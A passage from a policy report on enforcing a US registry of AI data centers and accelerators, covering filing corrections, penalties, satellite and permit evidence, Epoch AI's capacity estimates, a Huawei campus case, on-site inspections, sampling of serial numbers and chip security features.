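Even careful operators will file wrong numbers. The 2024 proposal gave companies 14 days to fix an incomplete filing after BIS noticed the problem, but it had no procedure for errors that companies found themselves.

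H.R. 9183, the House bill on AI's environmental impacts, is more lenient. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator that failed to report to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months of the due date. Six months is a long time to allow for a missing report, since a site growing at the leaders' pace would be 59 percent bigger by then. That period would better suit a disputed detail in a report that had arrived on time.

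The Corporate Transparency Act has the best model for errors that companies find themselves. It protects a person who files wrong information from penalties if they correct it voluntarily within 90 days of filing, unless they knew it was wrong and meant to evade the law. A compute registry might need a longer period, because an operator that counts its stock twice a year could take six months to find a mistake. The protection should end once officials announce an inspection or ask about the figure. Otherwise an operator could hide 5,000 accelerators and avoid penalties by reporting them as an error the day before the inspectors arrived.

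The registry should keep the original figure beside the corrected one, with the date of the correction and the reason for it. A single correction of 100 accelerators is little cause for concern, but an operator whose corrections always add accelerators may be declaring late on purpose.

### Penalties

The bills' daily penalties range from $20,000 to $1 million. The table compares them with an operator's daily revenue if each H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s brings in $4.8 million a day, and one with 18,000, near the 25-megawatt threshold in the two Senate bills, brings in $864,000.

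| Bill (all proposed) | Penalty per day | Conduct | Share of revenue, 100,000 H100s | Share of revenue, 18,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S. 4213** | $20,000 | Negligent violation | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| **S. 5054**, lower tier | Up to $50,000 | Negligent failure to file | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| **S. 5054**, upper tier | Up to $100,000 | Knowing failure to file, or a knowingly false or misleading report | 2.1% | 11.6% |
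| **H.R. 10950** | Up to $1 million | Missing, incomplete or misleading report | 20.8% | 116% |
| **H.R. 9183** | Not specified | Report more than six months late | — | — |

The figure for H.R. 10950, Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, comes from Edwards. At the maximum rate, an incomplete form would cost a small operator more than its entire revenue, but would cost the owner of a million accelerators only about 2 percent of its revenue. H.R. 9183 would base its penalty on the facility's size and the length of the delay, which is fairer, but it gives no amounts. The GRID Act's penalty of at least $1 million a day is for breaking its rule on off-grid power, not for failing to report.

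Durbin's bill would require officials to fine operators a fixed $20,000 for each day they are late, adjusted for inflation every three years. An operator three days late would owe $60,000, and one a year late would owe $7.3 million. The fine would apply only where operators report to the federal government, because states with their own programs would set their own fines.

King & Spalding warns that daily penalties under Warner's bill could grow large before an operator corrected a single defective disclosure. An error that went unnoticed for a year could cost up to $36.5 million at the upper rate. The law firm reads both penalty tiers as covering misleading reports, but in the text Warner's office published, the lower tier covers only negligent failure to submit a report. An honest mistake in a report filed on time would therefore arguably carry no penalty. The firm also notes that the bill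 doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the money.

None of these sums would deter a company with a strong reason to hide machines. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 undeclared accelerators are worth about $1.75 billion a year, and the upper-tier fine in Warner's bill would be 2 percent of that. The 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, under which willfully withholding information carries a fine of at most $10,000 but also up to a year in prison. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If a named executive had to sign each declaration, the risk of prosecution would probably matter more to that person than the fine would to the company.

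## Evidence available from outside the site

Officials can check part of a declaration without the operator's help. A large data center is visible in satellite images, and its builder needs permits that the public can often read. This evidence can confirm that a site exists and show how far construction has gone. It gives only a rough figure for the site's power, and it doesn't show which accelerators are inside or who uses them.

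### Satellite photographs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts can recognize in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. The data hall is usually the largest building, with a flat, pale roof. An American substation is an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames. Backup generators are plain boxes in rows beside the hall, and cooling units are boxes with fans on top. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but it is surrounded by trucks and loading areas instead of cooling units.

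Photographs are most useful during construction. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said that its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations. The frame was only nearing completion in August. The April announcement also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Officials would have the same problem interpreting a declared stage such as "partly operating" unless the form defined it.

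Outside observers can see less once a site is finished. At xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, an analyst saw that a new substation was about as big as an older one planned for 150 megawatts and inferred that it had about the same capacity. The local utility had announced a further 150 megawatts for the site, so the inference was sound. But a substation's size indicates how much power it could deliver, not how much the site uses.

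High-resolution satellite images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $2,000 an image, photographing 200 sites four times a year would cost $1.6 million, which a federal agency could easily afford. Clouds are a bigger problem than cost, because they can hide a site on the day the satellite passes.

### Heat and exhaust gases

A thermal camera records heat from roofs, chillers and substations, so it could help show whether a finished hall is running. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. It takes images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is fine enough to separate buildings but too coarse to count fans. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

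SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect from thermal images when a data center goes live. SatVu sells these images, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery as a topic for future research, so officials should treat it as a promising but unproven way to tell whether a hall is on. Estimating the hall's power use from its roof temperature would be harder, since sun and wind also change that temperature.

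Satellites can detect exhaust from on-site power plants too. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the contiguous United States every hour. Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data center in Memphis, gets power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi. The researchers tracked the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions as they rose and found them far higher than its permit implied.

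Nitrogen oxide readings from the TEMPO satellite instrument could help with sites that generate their own power, but they are only an indirect measure of electricity. High emissions could mean that the operator ran more turbines than it declared, or that its pollution controls were working badly. Each TEMPO pixel covers about nine square kilometers, so the method suits very large plants without other big polluters nearby.

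### Permits, filings and people

Permits often contain details that a photograph can't show. An application for an air permit may include blueprints, the address, the owner's name, the number of buildings planned and a list of generators. It is also one of the best sources on future construction. But a permit only records a plan, and the company may build less or build later. Some local governments also don't put their permits online.

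Company disclosures are more uneven. The developer Crusoe gave the Abilene campus's power capacity and GPU count in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted figures for both Colossus sites on social media. Many companies disclose nothing comparable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's biggest data center tenant doesn't file the annual report that American securities law requires of listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed on any stock exchange. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. An American registry would face a milder version of this problem with private operators.

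People who work at a site or live near it can supply facts that no document contains. Neighbors notice trucks, generator noise and new power lines, but like the residents of Boyce, they may not know what the project is. Construction workers and cooling technicians know more, and an employee may know how many accelerators are in each hall. An employee may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so a tip justifies a closer look at a site but is seldom enough to prove a violation.

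In Memphis, people outside the site used several kinds of evidence to track the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus cluster. Lawyers counted the turbines from aerial photographs, after which residents complained and xAI began removing some. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, within the county's limit of 15.

### How Epoch AI estimates computing power

Epoch AI combines these sources in a public database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a process with roughly six steps:

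1. Analysts learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or earlier research, and find it on satellite images.
2. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. This works best with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.
3. They use a statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove.
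4. They convert the total into electric power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat.
5. If they don't know which accelerators the site holds, they infer the model from estimates of what the company had bought by the previous quarter, and calculate how many the power could run.
6. They compare the result with permits, company statements and any other figures they can find.

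The fourth and fifth steps use two formulas:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

accelerators = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's Blackwell racks, covers the rest of the server and the network.

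Suppose a building has 60 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the overhead is 1.1, and each Blackwell chip draws 1.2 kilowatts. Then

60 × 2 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 109 MW and 109,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 52,000

so the building could run about 52,000 accelerators. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so they have the computing power of about 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI compares speeds at 8-bit precision. Its figure of about 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator is higher than the 1.8 for a Blackwell rack alone because it includes equipment outside the rack.

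Epoch AI estimates the whole site's demand by multiplying IT power by the site's peak PUE. Unless it has better information, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The building in the example would need 131 or 153 megawatts, depending on who ran it.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best published test is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and one such ton is 4,396 watts:

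144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. Epoch AI has been able to make such a comparison between its model and a known cooling capacity only twice, and reports that the model was nearly exact both times.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI has compared the model with less direct figures, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data, so this is a weaker test than it seems. Epoch AI claims more cautiously that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts.

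Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at the Abilene campus, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It chose 147. Its estimates for the first Colossus data center ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium accelerators each.

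Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database covered over a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025 and 38 by May 2026. It leaves out most data centers that began operating before 2024 and many smaller than 100 megawatts.

Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. One entry could therefore correspond to several sites in a registry, so officials would have to check which buildings each entry covers before using it.

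### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has a large data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that the campus had about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone's buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably held no powerful AI chips and left them out of the capacity estimate. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling equipment. Their combined IT capacity, estimated with the cooling model, was 286 megawatts.

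The next step was to work out which buildings were running. Some satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. In another image, water vapor appeared to be rising from at least one cooling tower. The table gives the dates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), with cumulative totals for the whole campus.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | Equivalent in H100s |
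|---|---|---|---|
| **June 11, 2025** | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| **May 12, 2026** | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| **August 18, 2026** | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| **December 22, 2026 (forecast)** | Building 2 nearly finished in August; local government reported a completion filing in September | 216 MW | 104,000 |

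The total for all four buildings is 216 megawatts rather than 286 because Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied. That rate comes from a report on the whole Horinger New Area, so this campus could be fuller or emptier.

Cottier and Bye also had to assume which chips were in the racks. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has its "hypernode" AI servers. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assuming four months between sale and use, they calculated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were running. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the newer chips account for almost all of the result:

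105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

With the 910Bs, the estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, and one-fourteenth is about 7 percent.

The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger has 3 to 12 percent as much computing power, so the claim that it has less than a tenth is likely but not certain. The interval also includes the reporting threshold that BIS proposed for American clusters in 2024, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. If Horinger were in the United States, officials with only this estimate could not be sure that its operator would have to report it under that proposal.

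As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their result with Huawei's total sales of about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11 percent of them, which is plausible. However, the check is only partly independent, because the sales figures are also Epoch AI's estimates, and Epoch AI had already used them to help decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

### What outside evidence cannot show

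A site's computing power depends heavily on its accelerator model, which can't be seen from outside. If the three working buildings at Horinger held Nvidia Blackwells, the same 170 megawatts could run the equivalent of about 203,000 H100s, two and a half times the estimate, and the buildings could look the same from above. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal so little about the type and number of chips. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show what is indoors, but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates of a site's capacity. Images can give a rough limit on a site's electrical power, but an official needs the chip inventory to convert that into computing power.

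Outsiders often have to guess who owns the machines and who rents them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry on another large Chinese campus, describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Even in the United States, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists the AI lab Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Permits don't reliably identify the owner either, because the company they name may be a shell.

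Photographs also do not show what the machines are doing. The fans run whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' questions. Power readings might distinguish the two, but they require a meter at the site.

### Testing a declared site

A declaration makes outside evidence much more useful, because officials know where to look and what they should find. They can check the declared number of halls, generators and substations against a photograph, and the declared construction stage against photographs taken over time. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used satellite images to validate records of 403 large American data centers, so a small team could probably check every site in a registry this way.

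Checking the declared number of accelerators is harder. Suppose an operator declares 60,000 Blackwells, which need about 125 megawatts of IT power, but a photograph of the cooling equipment suggests 200 megawatts. If that estimate could be too high by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be as low as 143 megawatts. That is still more than the declared chips need, so officials would have good reason to ask about the difference. If the operator had instead declared 70,000, which need about 146 megawatts, the photograph would be consistent with the declaration, even though 200 megawatts could run about 96,000.

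The operator in the first case may also have an innocent explanation. It may have installed cooling for racks that haven't arrived, or keep spare units in case some fail. One hall may hold ordinary servers. The model will also produce false alarms, since one in five of its estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Among 200 sites with accurate declarations and full racks, about 40 would look suspicious. The cooling estimate is therefore better for deciding which sites to examine first than for accusing anyone. The utility's meter is a better source on how much power a site actually uses.

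### Searching for undeclared sites

Finding an undeclared site is a different task because there is no declared location to start from. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find from images alone. Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a lead. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found newly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by luck, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers, while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

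Most published work on hidden sites concerns international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to halt its development. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require countries to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Appendix D rates the methods a government could use to find them within its own borders. The table gives some of these ratings by cluster size, in H100-equivalents.

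| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and aircraft** | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | — | — |
| **Power monitoring** | Somewhat | Somewhat | — | — | — |
| **Supplier records** | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| **Interviews and other human sources** | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
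| **Whistleblowers** | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

A rating of "somewhat" means a government could not rely on the method. The ratings are the judgments of Scher and colleagues, and a trial would be stronger evidence. For example, an agency could give analysts a region where it already knows every large site and count how many they find.

The draft's timetable reflects the same limits. Governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest would take until the second year.

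In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what known sites do, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips will fail first. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, smaller sites will matter, and these are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They also found that the proposals gave more attention to controlling known sites than to the other two tasks.

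Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on earlier work, estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number of sites above that size is manageable. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 worldwide, though there must be many more now. Below that size, analysts would have to search many more buildings, which look ordinary. A site just under the limit could still matter, since 10,000 H100s can reach Anthropic's recommended training threshold in about a month.

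Ownership data has gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.4 million. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. These chips are not necessarily being hidden, since universities and small firms buy accelerators too.

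The same paper says that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, compared with 46 percent in the December figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts chips and the second counts computing power, and the largest sites tend to have the fastest chips. The database has probably also grown since the paper's data were collected.

In reply to the objection that countries would cheat by running covert projects, MIRI argues that supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a large covert project hard to hide. That seems right for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* similarly argues that the massive chillers these sites need are hard to hide. For small sites, however, MIRI's table shows that the government would depend mostly on suppliers' records and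 whistleblowers.

Enforcing a domestic registry is easier than verifying a treaty, because officials would mostly be looking for companies rather than another government's secret program. A company that builds a 50-megawatt data center in Texas normally needs contractors, lenders, permits and either a grid connection or a power plant, and it can't order everyone involved to keep quiet. Satellites can also reliably detect data centers a fifth that size. The search would be much harder if the registry also covered every site with 1,000 H100s, which draw about 1.4 megawatts and fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. Officials would probably learn of such a site from the company that sold the machines.

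## Comparing the declaration with the evidence and inspecting the site

Officials could check much of a declaration without visiting the site, by comparing it with the records of suppliers, utilities and satellite companies. If the figures did not match, they would ask the operator why and, if necessary, send inspectors. The invented example below follows one declaration through this process.

### Comparing the figures

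An operator declares 120,000 Blackwell accelerators installed, 3,000 spare and 2,000 returned to the supplier. It also declares a connected load of 300 megawatts, a PUE of 1.2, and 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server and the network. At full load the installed machines would draw

120,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.2 ≈ 259 MW

The utility's meter shows an average of 210 megawatts, or 81 percent of that. Suppliers report delivering 128,000 accelerators, and the cooling equipment in satellite images looks big enough to remove about 400 megawatts of heat.

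| Quantity | Based on the declaration | Other evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators received** | 125,000 | 128,000 (suppliers) | 3,000 |
| **Average power** | Up to 259 MW | 210 MW (utility) | Fits |
| **Cooling** | 238 MW needed | 400 MW (images) | 162 MW |

The 238 megawatts is the 216 that reaches the computing equipment, plus a tenth for other sources of heat. Estimates from images are often wrong by a factor of up to 1.4, but even if the 400-megawatt estimate is too high by that much, the site would still have 286 megawatts of cooling, so it probably has more than its declared machines need.

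The meter reading fits the declaration, but it is weak evidence. About 97,000 accelerators running constantly at full load would also draw 210 megawatts, and another 3,000 would add at most 6.5 megawatts. A site's power use can easily vary by that much from week to week, so officials who looked only at electricity would have had no reason to question the declaration.

The 3,000 accelerators are only 2.3 percent of the deliveries, but they have the computing power of about 7,500 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold that Anthropic has recommended, in 39 days.

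The declared connected load is also 41 megawatts higher than the declared accelerators would draw at full load, which would be enough to power about 19,000 more accelerators.

### Innocent and worrying explanations

| Difference | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3,000 accelerators** | Some were still on a truck, or went to the operator's other sites | The operator sold them secretly or runs them at an undeclared site | Where is each serial number today? |
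| **162 MW of cooling** | Spare units, or a hall still waiting for its machines | An undeclared hall with its own generators | Is the extra cooling running, and what powers the hall it serves? |
| **41 MW of connected load** | Ordinary servers, or chillers that work harder in hot weather | Undeclared accelerators | What equipment is on each circuit? |

Officials can rule out some explanations by combining the evidence. The missing 3,000 accelerators would need only about 6 megawatts of cooling, so they can't account for the extra 162 megawatts. Using all of that cooling would take about 82,000 more accelerators, and no supplier reports having delivered them. An undeclared hall of that size is therefore unlikely, unless the operator bought the machines second-hand or from a supplier that files no reports.

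The suppliers and the operator have both filed serial numbers, so a computer can match the two lists and identify the 3,000 units in seconds. Officials send that list to the operator, which gives three answers:

- A supplier invoiced 20 racks, with 1,440 accelerators, before the reporting date, but the operator signed for them four days after it.
- The operator moved 17 racks, with 1,224 accelerators, to its site in Ohio. The declaration for that site includes the same serial numbers.
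- It can't account for the other 336, which arrived as 84 loose server trays of four accelerators each.

At $30,000 each, the 336 accelerators would be worth about $10 million. A registry needs a plan for cases like this, where the evidence is suspicious but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps, starting with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation. If doubts remained, officials could demand more intrusive checks of the part in question, order a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. An inspection would be a proportionate response to 84 missing trays, but shutting down all 120,000 accelerators would be excessive.

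### What inspectors would do at the site

Inspectors would bring the declaration, the list of serial numbers and the map of the halls. They would walk through every room, including those marked as storage, because an operator hiding a hall would label it as something else. At 72 accelerators per rack, the site should have about 1,667 racks, which two people could count in an afternoon. The count would reveal a missing row but not empty cabinets or dummy servers. A smuggling group allegedly used dummy servers to fool auditors in Southeast Asia.

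To check that the machines are real, the inspectors would choose accelerators from the list and watch an employee read their serial numbers through the monitoring software. They would also have a technician pull out a few trays and compare the labels with the serial numbers, in case someone had altered the software. Spare units would have to be unboxed to be checked.

The inspectors would then read the main meter, the meter for each hall and the generators' meters, and compare the main reading with the utility's figure for the same 15 minutes. A hall that drew power but was missing from the map would show up as a gap between the main reading and the sum of the others.

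Inspectors would check the network by following the cables from a few racks to the switches and counting the links leaving each hall. If the operator had declared two separate clusters, it would have to explain a thick bundle of fiber between the halls. The inspectors would read the full network diagram on site and leave it there.

Tenant contracts should add up to no more than the declared number of accelerators. Job logs can be checked against the power readings. Suppose the logs show that the accelerators were busy 60 percent of the time. If a server draws 82 percent of its maximum when busy and 25 percent when idle, the average is

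0.60 × 82% + 0.40 × 25% ≈ 59%

or about 153 megawatts for the site. The meter shows 210, so 57 megawatts would be unexplained. Either the logs omit some work or other equipment uses the electricity. Inspectors would need power figures for the machines actually installed.

Inspectors should also talk to the technicians separately, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another on details such as when a row of racks arrived.

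At the invented site, the inspectors find one spare cooling unit for every four in use, which raises the expected cooling from 238 to 298 megawatts. They also find an empty hall with another 100 megawatts of cooling and no racks. The spare units and the empty hall together explain the satellite estimate. Storage servers and an allowance for hot weather account for the 41 megawatts. The 84 trays are not in the building, so the inspectors refer the case to export investigators.

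Inspectors can do all of this with existing tools. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could immediately start sending people to count chips and install security cameras, which would record any accelerators removed after the inspectors leave. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready yet.

### How many serial numbers to check

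Reading 120,000 labels would take months, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a share *f* of the entries is false, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true one. For *n* checks,

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance.

| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 120,000 | Checks needed |
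|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 59 |
| 2.5% | 3,000 | 119 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 120 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends very little on the size of the site, so 299 would work about as well for a million accelerators as for 120,000. At three minutes each, 299 checks would take about 15 hours, or one day for two teams. Small frauds take many checks to find. If only 1 percent of the entries were false, 59 checks would have a 45 percent chance of finding one. Baker and colleagues caution that methods based on sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

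Even 299 correct entries would not prove that the whole list was accurate. If 600 of the 120,000 were false, the inspectors would have a 22 percent chance of missing all of them.

The formula works only if the inspectors choose at random from a complete list. If the operator leads them to its best-kept hall, the result applies to that hall alone. The inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves, after the operator has filed the list and can no longer change it.

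A complete list matters just as much. The 336 missing accelerators are not on the operator's list, so inspectors could check every entry on it and find nothing wrong. To find machines that the operator has left out, they would also have to pick random positions on the floor and check whether the machines there are on the list. To find units that have left the building, they would need the suppliers' list.

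Checking one accelerator in each of 299 racks is much better than checking every accelerator in a few racks, even if checking whole racks saves time. False entries tend to come in groups, since a missing rack makes all 72 of its entries false. If 1 percent of the racks were missing, inspectors who chose five racks at random would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding a missing one. The formula would give a 97 percent chance, because it would treat the 72 checks in each of the five racks as 360 independent checks.

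Inspections should also be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes a bill in Congress for listing "periodic" audits of exported chips without requiring random timing or very short notice. A company that knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the principle is right and applies equally to a registry. An operator could borrow racks from another site to fill a gap if it had a week's warning, but not if it had only two hours.

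### Technical aids and their readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own once fully developed. The table shows how each might help with a registry.

| Layer | How it could help | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chip** | The chip confirms its identity and logs its work | Supplier may be untrustworthy, older chips may need replacing | Some features common, strong versions need research |
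| **Network taps** | A device copies data passing between chips and compares it with declared jobs | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| **Power and other sensors** | Readings show whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Also needs a small cluster that both sides trust, to rerun jobs | Needs research |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees report false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Available now |
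| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Available now |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Analysts find sites and deals that nobody declared | Others can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

According to the paper, a government determined to cheat could probably circumvent the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers have made substantial progress. An imperfect sensor might still be good enough for a domestic registry. Intelligence agencies would be poorly suited to checking American companies, so investigators with subpoenas would do it instead.

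The paper also divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work is what the operator claims, confirming that it follows the rules, finding undeclared work on declared machines, and finding undeclared machines. An operator who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task officials do worst. Better power sensors at a declared site would achieve little if nobody collected suppliers' records, because the operator could run its secret work on undeclared machines elsewhere.

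#### Chips that confirm their identity

Identity checks would be the most useful chip feature for an inventory. Some accelerators have secure boot, which is meant to stop a chip from running unapproved system software, and a secret key that the chip can use to sign messages. An inspector could send each accelerator a random number and check the signature it returns. A dummy server couldn't produce a valid signature, and software could test all 120,000 accelerators instead of a sample.

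A signature shows that a real chip responded, but not where it was. An operator could forward the request to a chip in another building. Timing the response, one of the location checks in the validated end-user rules, could show that a machine was still in the country but not whether it had moved across the street. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main point of attack, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Switched-off chips can't respond, so an inspector would still have to check the 3,000 spares.

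Baker and colleagues report that companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced versions of a related feature called Confidential Computing. It is designed to let two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues still expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions.

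As an alternative to better chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each accelerator and monitors it, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing machines. Operators would understandably worry that a false alarm could destroy an accelerator.

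#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of this technology for exports. The Chip Security Act would have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The options could include on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026). The bill cleared committee in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

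Industry has disagreed about whether location tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both statements from an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

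The bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill in November, and it remains a proposal. In the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, using techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. Rehman points out that the department could choose audits, location signals or another option, and would not have to require them all. The requirement would apply to chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover a site in Texas. But if Nvidia built location signals into its exported chips, it could presumably offer them on chips sold in the United States, and a domestic registry could use those signals.

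### The power to inspect

BIS already has some legal authority to enter American data centers, though it was not written for a registry. The Federal Register notice for the 2024 proposal quotes the Defense Production Act, which lets the president inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person where necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. The proposal cited this power, but its reporting process consisted of notices and written questions. A registry that Congress created under a different law would not automatically have this inspection power.

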